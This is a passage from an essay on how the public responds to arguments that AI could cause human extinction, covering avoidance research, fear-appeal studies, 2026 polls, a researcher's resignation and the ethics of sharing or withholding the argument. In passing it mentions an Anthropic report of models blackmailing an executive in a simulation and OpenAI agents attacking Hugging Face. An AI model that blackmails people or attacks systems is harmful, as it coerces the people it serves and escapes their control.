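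Failed prophecies also affect how people interpret believers' behaviour. If previous groups who expected the end gave away their savings and talked of nothing else, a friend who does the same will remind people of those groups. His distress can then make them think he is wrong, even if it looks from outside as if it has frightened them away. They aren't avoiding the argument to spare themselves pain, and would be willing to hear his reasons if they had nothing more important to do.

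Disbelief can't explain everyone, though, since 63% of Americans in Politico's poll saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity. Many of them may think they already know the important part, and others may be tired of the subject. Information overload was among the better predictors of avoidance in Offer and colleagues' review, and Siebenhaar and colleagues cite a survey in which two thirds of people felt they needed breaks from news about COVID-19. After the headlines of September 2026, someone might well skip an essay on extinction for the same reason. This kind of avoidance would happen even if the argument didn't distress the people who believe it.

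### A direct test

None of these studies showed people a believer and then measured whether they looked into what he believed. Such an experiment would not be especially hard to run.

Researchers would recruit adults who had never read the doom argument and ask for their p(doom). Each person would then watch one of four two-minute videos, chosen at random. In three of them, the same actor would say that she had read the argument and thought AI would probably kill everyone. She would be calm in one, despairing in another, and purposeful in the third, with a campaign to work on. She would state the same probability in all three, because otherwise viewers might respond to the number instead of her mood. The fourth video, a control, would show someone talking about gardening.

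Each participant would then choose one of four texts to read for ten minutes, with the same pay whichever they chose: the doom argument, a rebuttal such as Barnett and colleagues', an article about how factories make computer chips, or a travel piece. The researchers would tell half of the participants that nobody would see their choice, and the other half that they would have to discuss it with a group afterwards. The three explanations predict different results.

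| What viewers respond to | Despairing believer, compared with a calm one | Purposeful believer, compared with a calm one |
|---|---|---|
| What the belief costs | Fewer choose the argument, even in private | As many or more choose the argument |
| Whether the belief is true | More choose the argument or the rebuttal, unless she seems cultish | More choose the argument or the rebuttal |
| What company it brings | Fewer choose the argument, but mainly when they must discuss it | More choose the argument, but mainly when they must discuss it |
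| None of these | No difference | No difference |

The rebuttal matters because someone who wants to know whether the believer is right has a reason to read either the argument or the rebuttal. Someone who only wants to avoid feeling the way she does would probably prefer the travel piece, but might choose the rebuttal for reassurance. To separate these motives, researchers could also ask people how they expected to feel after reading the argument and whether the video had changed their p(doom).

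If 30% of people chose the argument after seeing the calm believer and 25% after seeing the despairing one, the study would need about 1,250 people in each group, or 5,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Field had about 22 for each text. Researchers should also exclude people with severe anxiety, as the REVEAL researchers did, and give participants somebody to talk to afterwards. Research on fear appeals (messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat) could help with the design, though it mostly concerns what people do after hearing the message.

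Viewers may not take the despair of a stranger, played by an actor on a screen, as a sign of how they would feel themselves, so the experiment might underestimate the cost explanation in particular. Researchers could get closer to the woman's situation by recruiting believers who were already going to send the argument to a friend. Each believer would add one of two true sentences, chosen at random, such as "I've lost some sleep over this" or "I've started volunteering because of this", and the researchers would count how many friends opened the link. Only believers for whom both sentences were true could take part, which would exclude most of the calm ones.

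## What happens when the public hears the arguments

Counting how many friends open a link would show who chooses to look at the argument, but not how they react to it. Several research groups have presented people with warnings about AI and recorded their opinions afterwards. Most participants had little choice about what they heard or read, so the studies are better evidence on whether people dismiss a warning than on whether they avoid one.

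### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising other people's objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote together, compares the anonymous answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

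The main question was how likely AI doom would be if companies went on developing AI largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range, so the median could move only in jumps. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one.

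| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, and all nine who changed their answer moved up. If up and down had been equally likely, the chance of all nine moving up would have been 1 in 512. People who already knew the argument had presumably made up their minds, like the experts in Field's survey, who hardly changed their views after reading. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have concluded that they hadn't known much before.

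The audience also started at 50% and had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction. Anyone who found the subject unbearable would have stayed at home. The speaker was one of the study's two authors, and people who had just listened to him for an hour may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously.

Kestin and Soares found that people became somewhat more confident in their estimates, and that the share who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. They didn't ask how anyone felt or check what anyone did later. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have left because they were upset or bored, or for unrelated reasons.

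### Readers who didn't ask for a warning

Paid participants are closer to the general public than people who volunteer because the subject interests them. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI as though it were a person affects public perceptions of it. To check that reading could change opinions in one sitting, they also gave 100 Americans a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from an academic overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on models that blackmailed an executive in a simulation. Each reader earned $16.50, and none had a background in computer science.

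Readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society afterwards, and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. Hou and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the results are if views changed than if they didn't. It was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for testing. The result was inconclusive for views on whether people might lose control of AI, the question closest to the doom argument.

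The first finding is more reliable because readers answered the same question about society before and after. The questions about testing were different, so readers may have expressed more doubt only because the questions changed. Hou and colleagues also compared the doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, not with those of people who had read something else.

The readers seem to have paid attention. They took a short test after each text, and 97 of the 100 scored at least seven out of nine overall. For the study's four neutral packets, the share who scored that well was between 81% and 96%. The questions on the neutral packets may have been harder, but there is no sign that frightening material made people skim.

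Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Some critics say it does, and that this suits technology companies. In three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants saw five headlines and opening paragraphs about either existential risk, AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

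The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. The effect on concern about present harms was inconsistent. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms were slightly more likely but would matter slightly less if they happened. Neither result held up in the third and largest experiment. People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

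Five headlines changed opinion a little and didn't displace other concerns. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would support or sign a petition and, in one experiment, how they felt about AI. The article doesn't include those results, which could have shown whether the warnings upset people or led them to act.

### Which warnings people say would move them

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

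Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though they came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method can only rank messages. Someone who would sign a petition on any of the six themes still has to put one last, and so does someone who would never sign anything. The ranking therefore can't show that warnings about extinction fail to move people, let alone that they put people off. Several of the researchers also work for organisations that try to mobilise the public about AI, and they argue for campaigning on everyday harms.

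Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score partly with terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own death defend their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. But they also cite a warning that did rouse the public, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war. The film must have reminded viewers of death as forcefully as any essay about AI. They reply that viewers in 1983 could picture the danger because they knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That seems right, but it implies that warnings about AI are weaker because the danger is unfamiliar, not because they mention death. Unfamiliarity can wear off, and the test was run nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

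### When fear leads to action

Health campaign researchers have studied fear appeals since the 1950s. In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some of these appeals work and others don't.

On her account, a person who hears a warning first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect him. If he thinks it minor or remote, he ignores it. If it frightens him, he then judges efficacy, meaning whether any response would work and whether he could carry it out. If he thinks he can do something useful, he tries to control the danger. Otherwise he tries to control his fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever raised it.

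Suppose two smokers see a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. One believes she can quit, and rings the clinic whose number is printed underneath. The other has failed to quit ten times, so he buys a case that hides the photograph. The warning has made him worse at thinking about lung cancer without helping him prevent it.

If Witte is right, people who hear that AI will probably kill everyone, and who think nothing can be done about it, are likely to turn away from the message. LeCun made a similar prediction when he said that prophecies of doom make people give up.

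In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this and other theories in *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis of 127 articles with 27,372 participants. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so the typical person who received one ended up further in the intended direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also told people they could do something effective, but messages without that assurance still worked to some extent. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired.

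This supports half of Witte's model. Efficacy helps, but fear without it seems to produce a weaker response rather than the opposite one. These findings may not apply to AI, for two reasons. Most fear appeals concern dangers such as smoking or disease, which readers usually know how to reduce even if the message doesn't tell them. A message about superintelligence that offers no remedy may leave people with none at all, which is a harsher condition than most of these studies tested. Participants in an experiment also have to look at the message, so the results would hardly reflect people who avoid such messages, like the man with the cigarette case.

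### What efficacy could mean for a citizen

A smoker can greatly improve her own chances by quitting, but an ordinary citizen can do almost nothing about her own risk from AI. If a million people campaigned for a treaty and together raised humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, each campaigner's average share of that increase would be one in a hundred million. Her campaigning would protect her far less than wearing a seat belt.

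If she counts everyone, the same share of one in a hundred million, multiplied by eight billion people, is 80 lives. (The numbers are invented, and a campaign might achieve nothing or do harm.) So she could be right to feel that she can't protect herself but wrong to conclude that acting is pointless. Appeals to personal fear may suit this danger badly, since the good reason to act is mostly about other people.

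Her sense of efficacy also depends on whether she thinks others will act, since a petition, unlike quitting smoking, needs many people to take part. News that many people want slower AI development might therefore raise her sense of efficacy more than another description of the threat would. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people had to do only once, which is a reason for the campaign to ask her to write to a senator this week rather than to join a movement for years.

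### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A test on a far larger scale than any experiment began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a thread of seven posts, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with everyone's lives. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He thought that many at OpenAI hadn't absorbed the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

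This was mostly testimony about what insiders believed, with little of their reasoning. In interviews he was more careful about present risks, though no less alarmed about the future. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told CNN current models posed no risk of extinction because they weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people, but told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called the word "doom" "kind of silly" but pointed out that industry leaders were on record as taking the possibility of extinction seriously.

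By 9 September the announcement had over 115 million views. Forlini (2026), in Fortune, reported more than 150 million the next day, and paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reported 169 million on the 13th. About two-thirds of the 169 million views came within a day or so. A view means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen, so these counts include people who scrolled past it in horror as well as people who read it all.

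Even so, Coxon's post drew far more views than earlier warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with a post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, warned that the world was in peril. His warning drew about a million views in two days, according to Lichtenberg, though The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* puts the total above seven million. Coxon was less senior than either man and had been at Anthropic for only four months.

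Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the audience had changed. Polls showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter. By September, 64% of Americans thought building data centres rapidly wasn't a good thing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), worries about electricity bills and jobs had already made AI a central issue in November's midterm elections. People angry about their electricity bills may be more willing to believe the worst of the companies that raised them.

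Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one. Coxon's 169 million views are therefore no reason to trust him more than Hinton, who gave a similar warning to a smaller audience in 2023.

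Coxon's colleagues may also have made a difference. Hubinger publicly confirmed that people at Anthropic believed AI could kill everyone, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). Amodei, the chief executive, wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Because Amodei mostly agreed with him, Coxon was harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee than Leike had been when he resigned.

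### What the critics said

The computer scientist Cal Newport found those replies more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made such claims before. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, thought the episode preposterous. He argued that Coxon's confidence rested on technology that doesn't exist, and that science fiction had primed people to believe him. He also argued that AI companies like to hear that their product could destroy the world because it makes the product sound powerful. He advised readers to ask anyone who predicts extinction exactly how it would happen, and claimed that believers never have specifics.

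Asking how it might happen is good advice, but the last claim is wrong. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a long story about one way it might happen, which a critic can attack in detail. The charge of marketing also fits Coxon badly, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. The charge may fit the companies better, but the polls suggest that warning of doom is a poor way to advertise to the public.

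Other critics complained that he hadn't told people how to respond. Forlini wrote that he failed to answer the most essential question, what anyone was supposed to do about it. The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* quotes one user who accused him of using the attention to offer "zero solutions".

That isn't quite fair, because NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him urging researchers at the laboratories to call for different conditions instead of just carrying on with their work, and suggesting that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. A researcher at OpenAI could act on the advice to researchers right away. But hardly any of the people who saw the post worked at an AI laboratory. For the rest, the post combined an extreme threat with almost no efficacy, so Witte's model would predict that many of them denied the threat or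 looked away.

### What the polls show

The firm Public First ran the Politico poll from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the 63% who saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity into 26% who saw a moderate risk, 20% who saw a significant one and 17% who thought it almost certain. That 17% share was the same on the left and the right. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the results of a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. For a baseline, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey for Yahoo News from eleven months before the resignation.

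| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First, September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Public First, September 2026 | Pausing AI development | 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
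| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | AI's effect on society | 39% negative, up from 36% in August |

The first two rows come from different questions, so the ten-point difference between them can't be read as a rise. A person might see a moderate risk of something she considers unlikely, as most people do with house fires. The first row does show that long before most Americans had heard of Coxon, about half of them told pollsters that AI would probably destroy humanity.

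Reuters/Ipsos did ask the same question before and after. The share of people who thought AI had a negative effect on society rose three points, to its highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March. But with samples of this size, a difference of up to about four points could easily be chance. If 169 million views changed the public's general opinion of AI, they changed it by only a few points.

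Pew Research Center surveys over a longer period show how slowly such opinions can move. Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. The rise coincided with both the release of ChatGPT and the first big wave of warnings about extinction, so either could have caused it. The question also doesn't mention extinction.

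People who accept that there is a risk disagree about what to do. In Public First's poll, the share who saw at least a moderate risk was 15 percentage points higher than the share who favoured a pause, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone can oppose a pause without denying the danger, for example because they think it would fail or give China the lead.

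Politicians reacted faster than public opinion did. Within about two days, according to Lichtenberg, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on out-of-control models. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence that month, though he had already been working on legislation. A week after the resignation, Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But the House of Representatives was in recess until November, and Trump rejected a ban.

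### Towards the subject or away from it

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some people exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but if these answers are accurate, at most about three in ten could have been avoiding that story. Many of those must have been busy or uninterested. The public as a whole didn't avoid the subject, although therapists heard from people who were upset by it.

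This doesn't refute Witte. By the time polling began, Amodei had published his proposals for slowing down and Altman had agreed with him, so the public was hearing both that everyone might die and that powerful people wanted to do something about it. A poll on 10 September, when Coxon's thread was nearly all most people had heard, would have been a better test. The news was also hard to miss, whereas the woman with the link has to decide to open it.

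People can also follow the news without looking into the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low from 2023 to 2025, despite the pause letter and the one-sentence statement that many scientists signed. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, after reports that a teenager had killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. The same search figures for September 2026, along with sales of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and donations to groups such as PauseAI, would show whether Coxon's readers did more than read the headline.

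According to SmarterArticles, most did not. It describes someone who reads that AI may kill everyone within ten years, mentions it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so there must be many people who both fear AI and use it. This is weak evidence that people avoid the arguments, because giving up a chatbot would make no measurable difference to the risk, and someone who believes the arguments could reasonably use one to help her write to her senator.

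This evidence suggests that people paid more attention to the subject in the autumn of 2026, and that most of those whom researchers warned took it a little more seriously afterwards. We don't know how many of them went on to look at the argument itself. The woman, for example, may have followed the story every night for a month without opening her friends' link.

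## Withholding, softening or stating the argument plainly

The friend who sent the woman the link could instead have kept the argument to himself, told her only that AI might cause serious problems, or said over dinner that he thought everyone would probably die. People who accept the argument disagree about which of these is right.

Some would withhold the argument from people who can't act on it. When a newcomer on LessWrong asked whether it was wrong to talk to strangers about doom, someone replied that AI is more like nuclear war than like AIDS or polluted groundwater, where ordinary people have to change their habits. The commenter said that a few people work on nuclear war full time, and that telling one's mother-in-law the world is doomed doesn't help them. People who work on biological risks often reason the same way. One argues that it is better to warn the people who need to know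 about a danger directly, since they are usually few and easy to identify, and a secret is much easier to publish later than to take back.

Others would soften the argument. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a LessWrong post that attacks this policy, sets out their usual reasoning. They would like AI progress to stop but consider that infeasible, so they argue for what they think they can get. They expect people to take their feasible proposals less seriously if they sound extreme, so they choose their words tactically, though they avoid outright lies. Softening the content in this way hides what the speaker believes. A speaker can also soften the delivery without hiding those beliefs, by asking whether the listener wants to hear something upsetting and finishing with something the listener can do.

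MIRI states the argument plainly. Several people advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic and stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas the public currently finds acceptable. MIRI (2024) replied that many organisations already do this, that audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message will motivate measures as drastic as a worldwide halt. It added that many people at these organisations privately agree with MIRI. Others think plain speaking is a matter of fairness. The newcomer on LessWrong regarded building a superintelligence as a grab for power, and thought people should at least know what future its builders have in mind for them.

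### A stranger at a party

A believer who brings up the doom argument unprompted with a stranger at a party is at worst being rude. He doesn't violate what medical ethics calls the right not to know. Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, define this as a patient's right that certain people, such as her doctor, not tell her medical facts she would rather not hear. They distinguish it from a right to ignorance, which anyone could violate by giving her unwanted news. For example, if a father tells his daughter that he has Huntington's disease, she learns that she is at risk too, but he hasn't violated her right not to know, because she holds it only against people like her doctor. The same applies to the believer, who isn't the stranger's doctor.

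But some of the reasons for the right not to know still apply to him. According to *The Right to Know*, the bioethicist Roberto Andorno thinks unwanted disclosure takes a decision away from the person it concerns. The right also seems strongest where people can do little with the information. Some bioethicists think this is why ignorance made sense with Huntington's, and *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* makes a similar point about test results that are too uncertain to act on. For most strangers at parties, the doom argument is both uncertain and hard to act on.

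The believer could first ask whether the stranger wants to hear the argument, but Davies and Savulescu think that asking can give away the answer. If you ask a traveller whether he would like to know if the bridge ahead is safe, he will guess that it isn't, so, as they put it, "the asking does the telling". Similarly, offering to explain why AI might kill everyone gives away the conclusion. But most people had heard the conclusion by the autumn of 2026, and the stranger can still decline to hear the reasoning. He is then like someone who knows that her parent's Huntington's disease gives her a 50% risk of having it too, and chooses not to take the test. Davies and Savulescu think such a choice can be well informed even though it leaves her less informed later. Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, likewise argues that people who decline a genetic test can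 still author their own lives.

If the stranger asks whether the believer is worried about AI, the believer owes him an honest answer. *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society* (Le and Chopik, 2025) describes honesty as sharing truthful information without lying or deceiving, which includes helping the other person understand it. The newcomer on LessWrong wondered whether to claim to be "mildly concerned" while feeling much worse, which would be a lie, though a common and kind one.

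It is less clear whether saying nothing is dishonest. According to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, people lie whenever they hide their beliefs in ways that predictably lead others to believe something false, whatever their intentions. Some readers objected that lies of omission are not lies, and a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, complains about this objection. The definition is reasonable for someone who works on AI policy and lets officials think he is only mildly concerned, because they rely on his opinion. It is too strict for a guest who spends the evening talking to a stranger about football. He can be honest and still let the stranger choose whether to hear the argument by saying, if asked, "Yes, I'm very worried. Do you want to know why?"

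### An anxious teenager

Suppose the parents of an anxious fifteen-year-old believe the argument and don't want her to read it. Philosophers might call this epistemic paternalism, a term coined by Alvin Goldman. According to *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Goldman meant someone who controls what an audience hears and substitutes his own judgement for theirs to improve their beliefs. The standard example is a judge who keeps a defendant's past crimes from a jury because the jurors would give them too much weight.

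Goldman's definition requires that the parents be trying to keep their daughter's beliefs accurate, as they are if they think she would treat a 10% risk as a certainty. If they simply want her to sleep, this is ordinary paternalism, and it may leave her beliefs less accurate. Jackson points out in *What’s Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?* that pure cases of epistemic paternalism are rare. Even the judge mainly wants the jury to convict the guilty and free the innocent.

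Jackson also defines epistemic paternalism more broadly, as interfering significantly and intentionally with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. This can include giving people evidence they don't want. If the girl's uncle makes her read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because he thinks she should have accurate beliefs about the future, he is being as paternalistic as her parents.

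Goldman thought that expertise could justify this sort of interference. Croce disagrees in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, arguing that a justified paternalist needs rather different qualities from those of an expert. That seems right here, since a mother may know exactly how her daughter takes bad news when an alignment researcher has no idea.

But even a perceptive mother might cause harm she doesn't foresee. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, argues that hiding evidence on one question can distort a person's reasoning on others, because pieces of evidence interact. A girl who has never heard the doom argument may misunderstand why her cousin resigned from an AI company, or choose a degree without knowing something she would have considered important. Joshi concludes that a paternalist has to be in an exceptionally strong position to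 judge, which few people are.

*On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes parents' power over a child's evidence as strong at first but usually waning over time. A fifteen-year-old with a phone has probably already seen Coxon's thread. If her parents say nothing, she may look for more late at night, with nobody to talk to.

Softening the delivery suits her best. Her parents can wait until she asks, then answer truthfully in as much detail as she wants. They can say that researchers disagree widely and that the median estimate in the latest large survey was 10%. If they put the risk at 90% themselves, quoting only the survey would mislead her about what they think, so they could add that they are more worried than most researchers. That is true and probably less frightening than hearing "90%".

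### A legislator

The duty to warn is an obligation to tell people of a danger they don't know about, when the warning could help them avoid it. Davies and Savulescu discuss John Stuart Mill's example of a traveller about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill thought you may grab him to make sure he knows about the danger, but once he knows, you have to let him cross if he insists. Davies and Savulescu think grabbing him is acceptable because he would surely mind falling into the river more than being grabbed.

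A warning helps the traveller because he can turn back. The stranger and the teenager can't avoid the danger, because the AI companies are exposing everyone to it. The duty to warn is therefore strongest towards people who could stop the companies, such as a senator on the committee that regulates them. She can't invoke the right not to know, because it covers facts about her own health, not dangers to her constituents. Even someone who would withhold the argument from people who can't act on it should tell her.

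People who believe the argument for AI doom disagree about how to present it to a legislator. Suppose an adviser puts the risk at 60% but tells her only that AI "poses novel risks", and asks for a law that makes companies report their safety tests. She may well support it. But he has given her no reason to vote for a treaty that halts development, so if he thinks one is necessary, he has made it harder to get. If she later hears him predict extinction on a podcast, she may wonder what else he left out.

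Largely for this reason, MIRI treats policymakers as its main audience. It expects the usual bargaining to weaken any bill, and thinks policymakers will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the technology would kill everyone, including their own children. It accepts that some people may stop inviting it to meetings, but expects a reputation for speaking plainly to help it more in the end. MIRI published this as a plan, without evidence that it works, and acknowledged that it was probably making some mistakes. That reputation also won't help with policymakers who dismiss MIRI's argument at the first meeting and never return to it.

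In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that a speaker's manner matters more than people realise, because listeners pick up on social cues. They treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if he treats the threat as obvious and serious. Soares bases this on his own experience, and he may be remembering mainly the meetings that went well. One reader thought the bolder statements worked instead because they left the listener free to disagree, which an opening such as "we can all agree" does not.

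Speaking plainly also requires stating one's own view. An adviser who puts the risk at 10% but uses MIRI's language because it sounds braver misleads the senator as much as one who says too little.

### The unilateralist's curse

Someone who believes the argument for AI doom might feel sure that sharing it does more good than harm and still have reason to hold back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can act alone and every member wants what is best for everyone. Each member estimates how much good the act would do. If the act would actually do harm, it will still happen if just one member overestimates its value enough to go ahead.

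Suppose fifty people know a dangerous secret, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If *N* is the number of people and *p* is each person's chance of error, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

The group's risk would fall to 5% only if each person's chance of error were about one in a thousand. The formula assumes people err independently. If all fifty have read the same blogs, they will tend to be wrong together, and the risk will be lower than 92%.

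Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

The proposed remedy is a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They might vote, or each might act only if they think most of the others would agree. If fifty people each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that most of them are wrong is practically zero. The slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" allows members to keep disagreeing in private.

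Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle doesn't clearly fit history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, even though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and notes that an earlier version of Bostrom's paper conceded that the principle might have told Galileo to stop. One reader replied that the model assumes everyone is pursuing the common good, and that many of the officials who kept Ellsberg's documents secret were not. These cases therefore support defying self-interested authorities more than ignoring well-meaning colleagues.

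The curse can also lead to silence. Bostrom and colleagues apply it to cases where any member of a group can spoil something good, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. If each of fifty moderators could delete a harmless forum post, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one would delete it would also be 92%.

The unilateralist's curse is a strong reason to consult others before revealing an unpublished way to train more powerful AI, but a weak one for the doom argument. The calculation gives the chance that a secret gets out, and the doom argument has been available in a published book since September 2025. A believer can't make it secret by keeping quiet. He can decide only whom he tells, what he emphasises and how he says it.

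Even then, the curse can apply to a particular listener. If ten adults agree not to raise the subject with the anxious girl, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that she can take it, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will tell her, so her parents would be wise to prepare for that conversation.

### What secrecy costs

If believers had kept the doom argument to themselves, critics couldn't have checked it. Barnett and colleagues could attack the comparison with evolution only because Yudkowsky and Soares had published it. MIRI wants to argue with technical audiences partly to test its own views. A private group might despair for years over a mistake that an outsider could have found quickly. People who withhold an idea also get little feedback on whether they were right to, because nobody sees the good it would have done.

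*My Mental Model of Infohazards* goes much further and calls a secret that several people know "basically just a power play". It argues that secrets leak, so in the long run either no one, one person or everyone knows something, and people who share a secret in the meantime are just enjoying an advantage. It concludes that anyone who knows a secret, and knows that someone else has it too, must publish it after warning the government. But a leak can sometimes be delayed for decades, and that delay can be well worth having. Bostrom and colleagues report that apparently only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works until the late 1970s, more than two decades after the first tests.

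The accusation is fairer when the people keeping a secret are also creating the danger. If the staff of an AI company believed that their work might kill everyone, told nobody and carried on, they would be deciding for everyone else to take that risk. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of something close to this.

Trying to suppress information can also publicise it, as Yudkowsky found with Roko's basilisk. When The Progressive, a small magazine, worked out the hydrogen bomb's mechanism and prepared to print it, the American government sued to block publication. The lawsuit made the article famous, and the government dropped the case in 1979 after a newspaper published similar information.

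Calling the argument an infohazard also has drawbacks. Suppose the woman's friend had told her that it was an infohazard and she was better off not reading it. He would have implied that the argument was true, and that he could bear it but she couldn't. She would have no way to check either claim. Religious sects that reserve their deeper teachings for members who are ready treat outsiders similarly, and PauseAI finds that newcomers already suspect believers of being a cult. If she concluded that they were a cult, she might reasonably lower her estimate and lose interest.

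Other people might become more curious. Nobody seems to have measured which reaction is more common, though researchers could easily add the label to the links in an experiment like the one described earlier. If the label does put people off, those who use it may conclude from this that the argument is too frightening for the public. An ordinary content warning avoids the problem. A sentence such as "This essay argues that AI will probably kill everyone, and some readers find it upsetting" gives her the information she needs without implying that the essay is right.

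### Leaving out a correct point

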